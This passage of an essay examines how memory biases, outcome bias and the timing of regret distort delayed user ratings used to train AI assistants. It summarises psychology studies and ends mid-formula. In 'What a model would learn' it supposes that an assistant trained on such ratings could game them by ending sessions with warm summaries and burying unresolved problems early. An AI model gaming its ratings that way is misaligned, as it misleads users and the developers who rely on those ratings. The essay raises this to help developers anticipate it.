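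Some hindsight labels depend less on memory than others. The customer who tries an 8K film on day 7 can see that his television won't play it, even if he has forgotten what the assistant told him. But to rate how helpful the assistant was, he has to recall the conversation, and perhaps the televisions he turned down.

### Adding up feelings and remembering them

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished two ways to measure how good or bad an experience was. Experienced utility is how the person felt at each moment, added up over time. If $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$, an episode of length $T$ has an experienced utility of

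$$\int_0^T u(t)\,dt.$$

In practice, researchers ask for a rating every minute or so and add up the answers. Remembered utility is the person's overall evaluation afterwards.

Adding up the feelings in an episode implies that more pain always makes it worse, a principle that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity. For example, nine painful injections are worse than seven by the pain of the extra two. People's overall ratings often violate this principle. According to the peak-end rule, a rating is close to the average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the end. In a related finding, called duration neglect, an episode's length hardly affects its rating.

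*Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) describes an early example by Varey and Kahneman. Someone in an uncomfortable situation rates their discomfort every five minutes from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

| | Shorter episode | Longer episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
| Total discomfort | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 | (8 + 4)/2 = 6 |
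| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |

Participants who read these lists judged the longer episode less bad, although it was the shorter episode with five more minutes of discomfort added. The peak-end rule predicts this, but so does averaging all the ratings. The example therefore shows that people don't add up discomfort, but not that they judge only by the peak and the end.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

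*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested how people remember pain. In one trial, people held a hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. Most still found the extra 30 seconds painful, but less so. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

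Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) collected pain ratings every minute from 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and 133 having kidney stones broken up. Patients' later judgments of their total pain were strongly related to how much pain they reported at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. They didn't remember long procedures as particularly unpleasant.

These were only correlations, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman ran a randomised trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This reduced average pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 out of ten. These patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the other half, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

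The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients who had the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for three factors that predicted returning.

The trial also doesn't clearly show that people prefer more pain. The modified procedure took only about a minute longer on average, and average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by length gives nearly the same total for both groups, roughly 100.

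Its correlations don't fit a simple peak-end rule either:

| Pain recorded during the procedure | Correlation with remembered discomfort |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.56 |
| Worst moment | 0.44 |
| Middle three minutes | 0.40 |
| Last three minutes | 0.33 |
| First three minutes | 0.32 |
| Length of procedure | 0.10 |

The average best predicted what patients remembered, and the end predicted it no better than the beginning did. Most patients had been sedated, which may have affected their memories, but length hardly mattered even among those who'd had no anaesthetic.

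### How much extra weight do peaks and endings get?

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66) between overall ratings of an experience and its peak and end. The peak and end can therefore account for about a third of the variation in ratings. The length of the experience had essentially no effect.

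But the average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well. Someone who enjoys a whole day will usually also enjoy its best moment and its ending, so ratings based only on the average would still correlate with both. To show that people give peaks and endings too much weight, researchers have to compare experiences with the same average.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, made this comparison statistically. They used experience sampling, sending 1,889 people in Germany and Poland four or five short surveys a day, at random times, to ask how they felt. After four weeks, everyone rated their general happiness, and some also answered one of two questions about the four weeks. The table gives the weight of each part of the record in predicting people's answers, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together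 exactly.

| Question | Average report | Happiest report | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average response? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average mattered most for every question. When people were asked to estimate their average response, their happiest and last reports made no detectable difference, though their happiest day and week still did. The extra weight on the last report may partly reflect people's mood when they answered the final survey.

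Peaks and endings may affect ratings less in late surveys. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which their influence weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, and people then relied more on general knowledge about that kind of event. The paper also notes that evidence for the peak-end rule is weaker for ordinary days than for intense experiences such as labour pain.

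Working with an AI assistant is probably more like doing a demanding mental task than having a colonoscopy. For such tasks, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that average, peak and final effort each helped predict how much effort people remembered, but total effort did not.

### Which parts of a chat count most?

Studies of chatbots disagree about whether the end of a conversation matters more than the rest. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), ratings of later replies generally predicted a conversation's final score better than ratings of earlier ones, which the paper suggests may be a recency bias. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn mattered more than one in an earlier turn. But in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*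 (2022), users seemed to put more weight on the first turns.

People who rate a conversation may be right to give its last turn extra weight. Someone looking for a restaurant might get three poor suggestions and then a good one, which is what they came for. A test for bias would need to compare conversations that were equally useful overall but had their best moments at different points.

### Rosy memories

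In 1997, Mitchell and colleagues reported that people's expectations and memories of trips were more favourable than their ratings during them. The researchers called this the rosy view. The trips included a tour of Europe and a bicycle ride through California. A follow-up survey might therefore find people pleased with an experience that they often disliked at the time.

Scharbert and colleagues found something similar in everyday life. People remembered the four weeks as happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation. But they also remembered more anxiety and stress than they had reported, by a larger margin, so memory seems to have exaggerated both positive and negative feelings. Some of the difference might arise because the surveys stopped by 6.30 pm and so left out people's evenings, which may have been more emotional than their days.

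### Remembering and defending a choice

People can also misremember options in a way that favors the one they chose, an error called choice-supportive memory. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had people choose between options such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. When people later tried to remember which features belonged to which option, they tended to attribute the good ones to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the one they had rejected.

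A customer who bought a television with poor sound might similarly remember the poor sound as a flaw of the one he turned down. He would then have less reason to regret the purchase, so a training label based on his regret would make the assistant's recommendation look better than it was.

People may not notice when someone misreports their choice to them, an effect called choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time and gave confident reasons for choices they had never made.

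Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison developers use to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and chose one from each pair. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

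About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed one without objecting. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary preference labels, because the swaps took place after participants had chosen. The result matters more for follow-up surveys that remind people what they chose, since many people may accept a wrong reminder and explain why they were happy with that choice.

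### Memory as something worth measuring

Memory arguably matters in its own right, because people use it to decide what to do next. Wirtz and colleagues (2003) asked students about a spring-break holiday before, during and after it. Students' remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether they wanted to take a similar holiday, but their feelings during the holiday did not. Redelmeier and colleagues found a link between memory and actual behaviour. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad.

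This is a good reason to ask for memories if the aim is to predict what people will choose. People may also enjoy remembering a holiday for much longer than the holiday lasted. But a choice that memories predict well can still be a bad one. In the cold-water experiment, people's memories led most of them to choose an extra 30 seconds of pain.

A more pleasant memory can also have benefits beyond comfort. If a gentler ending makes a patient more willing to have another colonoscopy, it may help doctors find cancer early, but a pleasant ending to a chat about tax usually has no such benefit.

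### What a model would learn

Even a small bias towards endings could have a large effect on training. Suppose a conversation has $n$ turns, $x_i$ is how satisfied the user was with turn $i$, and the later rating is

$$H = a\,\frac{x_1 + \cdots + x_n}{n} + b\,x_n.$$

In a conversation of $n$ turns, improving an ordinary turn by one point raises the rating by $a/n$, while improving the last turn by one point raises it by $a/n + b$. Suppose the average has a weight of $a = 0.8$ and the ending has a weight of $b = 0.2$. In a ten-turn conversation, improving the last turn by one point raises the rating by 0.28, compared with 0.08 for any other turn. In a 50-turn conversation, the figures are 0.216 and 0.016, so the last turn has more than 13 times as much effect.

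A model trained on such ratings might learn to end a muddled hour of tax help with a warm summary and congratulations, and to mention unresolved problems earlier. If users neglect duration, the training would also do little to make the model save people time, because an assistant that takes 40 minutes over a 20-minute job could get nearly the same rating as one that takes 20. If the most enjoyable moment counts extra, one especially enjoyable reply could make up for several mediocre ones.

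These predictions come from studies of human memory, not from training a model on delayed ratings. An assistant often can't tell which turn will be the last, and this would limit how well it could exploit the bias. But it could learn to recognise signs that a user is about to leave, or to make every reply sound like a good place to stop.

### Checking memory against a record

Developers could avoid relying on memory by asking people to rate each part of a conversation as it happens. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses conversations with a satisfaction score for every turn. But these scores measure immediate approval, so they have the problems that hindsight labels are meant to solve.

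Experience sampling is more useful as a check on late ratings than as a replacement for them. A developer could ask a small random group of users to score every turn and then survey them later. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much extra weight people gave to the ending, which is $b$ in the equation above. Scoring every turn might change what people remember, but there is some evidence that it doesn't. According to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Fredrickson and Kahneman found that people gave films similar overall ratings whether or not they had rated them moment by moment.

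The day reconstruction method, which interrupts people less, asks them to divide a day into episodes, such as commuting or lunch, and say how they felt during each. In research cited in the same paper on Chinese medicine, the best predictor of how people rated the day was their average feeling across episodes, weighted by how long each lasted. People largely ignored endings. A survey could similarly ask about each stage of a long project with an AI assistant. People still have to remember the stages, though, so it is better to ask soon afterwards.

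Changing the question takes even less effort. In Scharbert and colleagues' study, participants' answers followed their recorded responses most closely when they were asked to estimate the average of those responses. However, they had spent four weeks giving those responses, and a user who had never rated anything might find the question harder.

Another option is to show people a record of an experience before they rate it, as Guo and colleagues did with screenshots of phone use. But Varey and Kahneman's participants had every discomfort rating in front of them and still neglected duration. Liersch and McKenzie thought that a list of numbers might encourage people to average, while a bar chart would let them see the total discomfort. When they replaced the lists with graphs, duration neglect disappeared. For a long conversation, a timeline showing how many minutes each step took might therefore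 work better than a transcript.

The record also has to be accurate. Wu's results suggest that many users wouldn't notice if a language model summarised a long conversation for them and got their choices wrong. Wu also cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, so an inaccurate summary could change what people want as well as what they remember.

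## Do people rate the advice or the luck that followed it?

People rate both the advice and the luck. They judge the same decision more favourably when it turns out well, even if they know the result was due to chance. Because of this outcome bias, hindsight labels can reward an assistant for lucky advice. Good and bad luck may cancel out over many users, but only if the labels record how much each person gained or lost. If they record only whether people were glad, collecting more labels can make a developer more confident in the wrong answer.

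### The same decision with different results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the account, and the man dies in another. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with instructions to evaluate "the quality of thinking that went into it".

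A later experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect the decider of having extra information. In one, a man chooses between $200 for sure and an 80% chance of $300 on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated choices like this one on a scale from −30 to 30.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment online with 692 people. Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong ran the replication and registered its plan in advance.

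| Study | Decision | Average rating after a good result | Average rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician chooses surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient chooses surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Baron and Hershey | Man takes the gamble (−30 to 30) | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician chooses surgery | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient chooses surgery | 1.76 | 0.90 |

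In the replication, the result shifted ratings by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and by 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The original effects may have been smaller because the students read both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Each person in the replication read only one version, just as a user who rates advice experiences only one result. However, the replication used a single scenario. Neither study had a group that rated the operation without learning the result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

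Results seem to sway people even when they believe results shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether results should count, and seven said no. Those seven still showed the bias, including some who were sure they had ignored the result. In the replication, only 44 people said that results shouldn't count, and they also gave higher ratings after a success. Most of the others thought that results should count, so a developer who asks users to rate "the advice" can expect many of them to rate the result.

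With oracle hindsight, the rater learns how every option would have turned out. This would have exposed the bad advice about dishwashers in Liang and colleagues' experiments, but when outcomes depend on chance, it lets the luck of the rejected option affect the rating too. In the gambling experiment, when the man took the certain $200, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

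### Lucky winners who chose badly

Baron and Hershey's last experiment set the result against the quality of the reasoning. They asked 111 students in a decision-making course to imagine another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with red and black cards in unknown proportions. In one condition, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one.

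Whether switching was wise depends on the first card. A red card suggests that the mystery deck has more reds than blacks, so the student should have stayed with it. A black card is a reason to switch. The student who lost therefore chose better than the student who won.

| Other student's result | More willing to let them decide again | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won both times | 13 | 1 | 15 |
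| Lost both times | 3 | 12 | 14 |

If these answers were training labels, they would reinforce the worse reasoning.

Baron and Hershey proposed a partial explanation for the bias: a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to support. A death on the operating table, for example, brings the 8% risk to mind. When students rated the importance of each argument, the results affected their ratings for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions, so something else must contribute.

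These experiments are about other people's decisions. Someone who rates advice they followed is partly judging their own choice, which Baron and Hershey didn't test.

### Hindsight bias is a different mistake

After the man dies in surgery, one person might say that the danger was obvious and the risk must have been more like 30%, which is hindsight bias. Another might accept that the risk was 8% and still call the decision bad because he died, which is outcome bias.

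Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, he gave people scenarios, told them the outcome, and asked how likely they would have thought that outcome if they hadn't known it, or how likely others would have thought it. They gave higher probabilities than people who hadn't been told the outcome. The outcome they were told also affected which facts in the scenario they considered relevant.

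Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities so that hindsight bias couldn't explain their results. In ordinary use, hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect the same rating. Suppose an assistant tells someone that a cheap flight connection works nine times out of ten, and they miss it. They may remember the connection as obviously too tight, and they may also resent the advice even if they agree it was reasonable. Showing them the original "nine times out of ten" could correct the hindsight bias. It probably wouldn't remove the outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's students had the odds in front of them and still showed it.

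### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decider had from information the judge also has. If the judge can't see the decider's information, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the information was poor or that the decider ignored it.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are sound and half are careless. Sound advice turns out badly 10% of the time and careless advice 40%. After a bad result, the probability that the advice was careless is

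$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.8.$$

A good result lowers the probability that the advice was careless only from 0.5 to 0.4, so it is weak evidence here, whereas a bad result is strong evidence. If careless advice failed only 12% of the time, a bad result would raise the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.55, because most failures would be bad luck. If the judge already knows that the advice was sound, the result shouldn't change their judgment of it.

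Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used this point to criticise research in their own field. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they argued that such research fails to show that judging by results is a bias. He replied that their criticism relies on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". For example, careless advice tends to turn out badly, but it doesn't follow that advice which turned out badly was careless. This is logically correct, but the calculation above only requires that the two kinds of advice fail at different rates. Hershey and Baron's criticism has less force against the 1988 experiments, where participants were told everything the decider knew, unless they didn't believe it.

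For advice from an AI system, the defence holds when users can't check what the advice was based on and the result depends heavily on whether the advice was sound. The customer whose television won't play 8K films has learned that the assistant's claim was false, and marking the assistant down for that isn't outcome bias. The defence fails for a customer who bought a good model but got a unit with a rare fault, if the assistant had quoted the correct fault rate. It is also weaker for a developer than for a user, because the developer can check the answer against the product details.

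A developer can also pool results from many users to check the assistant's estimates, which few individuals can do. Baron and Hershey point out that drawing cards teaches us about a deck only if we don't already know what is in it. One missed connection may be bad luck, but if 400 out of 1,000 users miss theirs, the assistant was wrong to say that people make the connection "nine times out of ten".

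### Judgments of AI advice

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people in an online survey to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, with each decision ending badly. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. Some people read that they had followed advice that proved wrong, such as waiting to buy tickets that then became more expensive. Others read that they had rejected advice that proved right.

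Participants rated their willingness to use the same adviser again on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.95 after they followed wrong advice and 3.75 after they rejected right advice. Stachowicz and Idzikowska note that they can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of its being wrong. Participants also knew little about how the adviser had reached its recommendation, so they may have been partly justified in judging it by the result. After following wrong advice, they were about as reluctant to return to the algorithm (1.86) as to the expert (2.04).

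A direct test of outcome bias would give people the same AI advice with the same stated odds and vary only the result. The closest evidence comes from finance. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which results affected people's trust in financial agents even when those results were due to chance.

Using an AI system may also change who gets the blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compared people who delegated a task to a machine with people who delegated it to a human. Observers judged them less harshly for a bad outcome if a machine rather than a human had caused it, but judged both groups the same after a good outcome. A rating of a decision made with AI help could therefore depend on how the rater divides responsibility, as well as on luck.

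### Does averaging over many users remove luck?

It does if two conditions hold. The results that the developer hears about must be representative, and ratings must rise in a straight line with how much people gained or lost. Suppose a result worth $x$ gets the rating $a + bx$, with $b$ positive. The average rating is then

$$\mathbb{E}[a + bx] = a + b\,\mathbb{E}[x],$$

so advice that leaves people better off on average also gets the higher average rating. Each user may be unfair to the assistant, but the unfairness cancels.

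Results can be unrepresentative even if everyone answers. An assistant that tells thousands of people to buy shares in a rising year will collect thousands of happy labels, all produced by the same piece of luck. If users' ratings have a shared source of luck with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and independent luck with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the average over $n$ users is

$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}.$$

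Adding more users averages out only the luck that differs from user to user. Users in the same year and market also share some luck, so the developer needs labels from different years or different markets. Sometimes the worst results produce no label at all. For example, a survey of bypass patients reaches only the survivors.

The straight-line condition is easier to break than it looks. The example below uses made-up numbers for two pieces of advice. The values measure how much better or worse off people are according to their own reflective preferences.

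| Advice | Usual result | Other result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (risky) | +7, with probability 0.9 | −40, with probability 0.1 | 2.3 |
| S (safer) | +5, with probability 0.8 | 0, with probability 0.2 | 4.0 |

S is better by 1.7 on average. Suppose the developer asks people whether they are glad they followed the advice, and everyone who came out ahead says yes. R then gets 90% and S gets 80%, even though everyone remembers accurately and answers fairly, because a loss of 40 counts the same as a gain of zero.

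Asking which of two results is better gives the same answer. If we pick one person who followed R and one who followed S, the R follower did better 90% of the time, since 7 beats both 5 and 0. The usual formula for turning choices into reward scores would give R a lead of $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2 points. More comparisons would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

With few labels, the disaster may not appear at all. If ten people follow R, the chance that none of them meets it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Ten reports without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a disaster rate as high as 26%.

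### What better labels would lose

In principle, asking people how large the gain or loss was corrects the ranking, but the usual five-point satisfaction scale isn't enough. Suppose people give a 5 for +7, a 4 for +5, a 3 for 0 and a 1 for −40. R then averages 4.6 and S averages 3.8. S would rank higher only if people gave the −40 outcome a rating below −7, and the lowest rating on the scale is 1.

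An answer in money or hours has no such floor, but rare large losses make the average jump around. R's results have a standard deviation of 14.1 and those of S have one of 2. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, each piece of advice needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(14.1^2 + 2^2)}{1.7^2} \approx 550$$

users. Many consequences also don't come in convenient units. Someone who followed advice to confront their brother can say that it went badly, but probably not that it cost them 40.

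A developer could instead keep the simple question and give extra weight to serious harm. If "glad" counts as 1, a neutral result as 0 and serious harm as −6, R averages 0.3 and S averages 0.8. Someone has to choose that weight, and setting it too high makes the assistant too cautious. In Baron and Hershey's surgery example, with success counted as 1 and life without the operation as 0, any weight on death above 11.5 would rule out the operation for everyone, however bad their pain. Weighting also can't help if no harm has been recorded yet. In that case, the developer would need evidence from similar advice or from published accident and failure rates.

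Showing raters several possible results, instead of the one that happened, removes much of the luck from an individual label. For example, they could read that nine people in ten gain 7 and one in ten loses 40. These frequencies have to come from records of earlier users or a world model like the one in Liang and colleagues' experiments, and any error in them would affect every label. Ten random draws would miss the large loss as often as ten real users do, so it is better to state the odds, or to include the rare case deliberately and say how rare it is. Raters still have to weigh a small chance of a large loss sensibly. It also seems wise not to tell raters which result occurred.

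The remaining option is to hide the result and ask someone to rate the reasoning. This removes outcome bias and hindsight bias, but it loses the information that made a later judgment attractive. A reviewer who sees only a confident answer about 8K is in the same position as the customer on day 0. Giving the reviewer whatever could have been known at the time, such as the product's real specifications and known failure rate, helps without revealing whether this particular set broke. The method then depends on the quality of those records and on reviewers with the expertise to use them.

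Rating the process can reveal problems that don't show up in the results. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026) compared AI decision aids that give a recommendation with aids built around weighing hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations lowered how much evidence they required before making a judgment, which changed the kinds of error they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. If one kind of error does much more harm than the other, two aids with the same success rate can differ greatly in value.

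A simpler option might be to let raters see the result but remind them to think about the decision. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, reduced the bias by drawing attention to people's intentions before asking for an evaluation. That finding needs to be retested before anyone relies on it, because Francesca Gino is one of the paper's four authors, and Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data in her joint papers, lists it among the studies under review.

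Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing decisions that turned out badly by considering them from the decider's point of view at the time. A developer who did this only for complaints would clear some unlucky advice but leave lucky advice with its high ratings. Advice R would go unreviewed nine times out of ten. Reviewing a random sample of all advice takes more work, since most of it will have turned out well, but it gives the developer a chance to find the risky recommendation before the loss of 40 occurs.

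## When does regret appear, and for which choices?

People usually expect a bad result to hurt more when it comes from something they did than from something they didn't do. In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul thought about moving his money from company A to company B but left it where it was, while George moved his from B to A. Both then found out that they would have been $1,200 better off with shares in B. *What is normal?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that 92% of 138 people thought George would feel more regret. Kahneman and Tversky explained the difference by saying that it is easier to imagine not doing something we did than doing something we didn't.

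This pattern seems to weaken or reverse over time, so what an assistant learns from regret may depend on when the developer asks people about their regret. If the pattern always held, training on regret would teach the assistant to recommend doing nothing whenever two options were equally good.

### A week and a lifetime

In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec noticed that people looking back on their lives mostly mention regrets about things they failed to do. They phoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and asked which they regretted more, things they had done or things they hadn't. Three-quarters said things they hadn't done. They also asked 77 people, from students to nursing home residents, to describe their biggest regrets. Excluding a few events outside anyone's control, 63% of the regrets were about things people hadn't done. Eleven were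 about not pursuing an interest, and none were about time spent pursuing one.

To see whether time made the difference, they told 80 students about Dave and Jim, who are both unsure whether to change universities. Dave stays, Jim transfers, and each later wishes he had done the opposite. The students said who would regret his decision more on learning it was a mistake, and who would in the long run. In a last study, 32 adults at places such as bus stops and laundries thought of their biggest regrets from the past week and from their whole lives.

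Yeung repeated these studies online with 988 people (*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, 2021). Richardson and Gilovich repeated the last one with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum (*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, 2023). Yeung's percentages below are calculated from the reported effect sizes.

| Question | Gilovich and Medvec | Yeung | Richardson and Gilovich |
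|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you regret more in life? | 75% inaction | About 63% inaction | |
| Who regrets it more at first, Dave or Jim? | 76% Jim (action) | About 62% Jim | |
| Who regrets it more in the long run? | 64% Dave (inaction) | About 58% Dave | |
| Which of your biggest recent regrets is worse? | 53% action | About even | 58% action |
| Which of your biggest lifetime regrets is worse? | 84% inaction | About even | 51% action |

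The reversal replicated, though more weakly, when people judged the story of Dave and Jim, but not when they compared their own recent and lifetime regrets. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the published version of this work by Yeung and Feldman (2022) as "mixed". Yeung suggests that the studies may use "action" in different senses. Jim changes something, whereas people recalling their own actions may think of anything they did.

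The museum visitors' answers moved in the predicted direction, from 58% regretting action more to 51%, but even over a lifetime most did not regret inaction more. Richardson and Gilovich suspect many visitors were young, and the original researchers had found teenagers evenly divided. Yet when Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, asked people for their greatest lifetime regrets, which dated back about 22 years on average, only 54% were inactions. Over time, regret over inaction may therefore become about as common as regret over action, but not clearly more common.

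Asking about people's biggest regrets can also exaggerate how much inaction hurts, because people pass up far more opportunities than they take. Gilovich and Medvec tried to rule this out by asking another 30 people to compare their single worst regret of each kind, and 21 regretted the inaction more. But the more regrets of one kind a person has, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. If 63% of regrets are inactions and the two kinds are equally painful, the worst one will be an inaction for about 19 people out of 30, which is close to 21. A hindsight label about a particular decision, like the regret scales that doctors use, avoids this problem.

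### Why the balance might shift

In *The Experience of Regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1995) argue that several causes work together, some of which reduce regret over actions. People who marry the wrong person can divorce, and people who take the wrong job can leave. When Gilovich and Medvec asked people to compare their most regretted action and inaction, 65% said they had made bigger changes to deal with the action. If people can't undo an action, they often find reasons to feel better about it, such as a friend they met in a job they hated.

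Other causes also make regret over inaction last. The fears that stopped someone from acting come to seem weaker, so the failure to act becomes harder to understand. For example, Cornell alumni who had graduated about three and a half years earlier thought an extra course would have hurt their grades and social lives less than current students thought it would. The imagined benefits of acting can also keep growing, since the consequences of not acting are "bounded only by the imagination". Many missed opportunities also remain open. Someone who never learned French could still start, and may feel a little regret whenever the subject comes up.

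For a developer, this means low regret doesn't always indicate good advice. A person who spent a year and most of their savings recovering from a bad move may no longer regret it when the survey arrives. The assistant would then get credit for the person's own efforts to recover.

### Regrets that hurt and regrets that don't

Kahneman disagreed with Gilovich and Medvec about what people feel in the long run. He thought regrets over inaction were mostly wistful, pleasant but sad daydreams about another life, and so not very troubling. He contrasted them with hot regret, the immediate and painful reaction to a bad result.

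Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman then ran studies together, reported in *Varieties of regret* (1998). They found that regrets over actions mainly brought hot emotions such as anger, while regrets over inaction brought both wistfulness and despair. Kahneman was right that many lasting regrets are mild, but some are painful, as Gilovich and Medvec had argued.

Wistful and despairing people would both answer yes to the survey question "Do you regret it?" Asking what they would do differently doesn't fully distinguish them either. Gilovich and Medvec point out that someone may wish they had bought Apple shares in the late 1970s without blaming themselves. It would be better to also ask how much the regret troubles them now.

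Shai Davidai and Gilovich proposed in 2018 that people's lasting regrets tend to be more about failing to become the person they hoped to be (the ideal self) than the person they felt obliged to be (the ought self). "The failure to be your ideal self is usually an inaction," Gilovich says in The Blog Herald's *Studies on regret suggest people are surprisingly good at making peace with their mistakes*. Failures of duty tend to be more concrete and easier to put right. For example, an apology may make up for an unkind remark, but someone who never became a musician has no similar remedy.

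If this is correct, an assistant trained to prevent lasting regret would tend to put ambitions ahead of obligations. But people may stop regretting a neglected duty because they made amends for it, so the lack of lasting regret doesn't show that the duty mattered less.

### When doing nothing hurts at once

Regret over inaction doesn't always take years to develop. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, asked Dutch students about two soccer coaches. One brings in three new players, the other keeps the same team, and both lose 3–0. These are the combined results of three experiments:

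| Previous match | Coach who changed the team regrets it more | Coach who changed nothing regrets it more |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams won | 91% | 9% |
| No information | 78% | 22% |
| Both teams lost | 31% | 69% |

A previous defeat mattered only if it gave the coaches a reason to change something. In another experiment, both coaches ran amateur teams. When the teams had lost their previous match to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who changed nothing. When the teams had lost to professionals, a result from which coaches could learn little about an amateur team, only 27 of 50 did. Students' views about which coach was more responsible for the defeat largely explained their answers about regret.

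Social expectations can have a similar effect. In Feldman's experiments, people expected less regret over action, relative to inaction, in a society or company that valued action. When there was also another reason to expect action, such as a previous defeat, they expected more regret over inaction.

These results are about how people think others will feel. But they suggest that even early labels won't always favour caution, because people who ask whether to leave a job are often unhappy in it.

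### A job abroad, labelled at three dates

Suppose a woman with a reasonably good job asks an assistant whether to accept a job abroad. The table shows what a survey might find at three dates, depending on whether she took it.

| Asked after | If she went | If she stayed | Advice that the labels favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | She is lonely and her flat is damp | Life is much as before | Stay |
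| A year | She has made friends, or has come home | She sometimes wonders about it | Could be either |
| Twenty years | She remembers the friends and the language she learned | She can't see why she was so afraid | Go |

The story of Dave and Jim gives a rough idea of how much the date could matter, because both of them made a mistake. Suppose a developer pairs a disappointed user who went abroad with a disappointed user who stayed, and treats the one with less regret as having received the better advice. If early reports split as in Yeung's replication, the usual formula for turning choices into reward scores gives staying a lead of

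$$\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49.$$

With the long-run answers, going has a lead of

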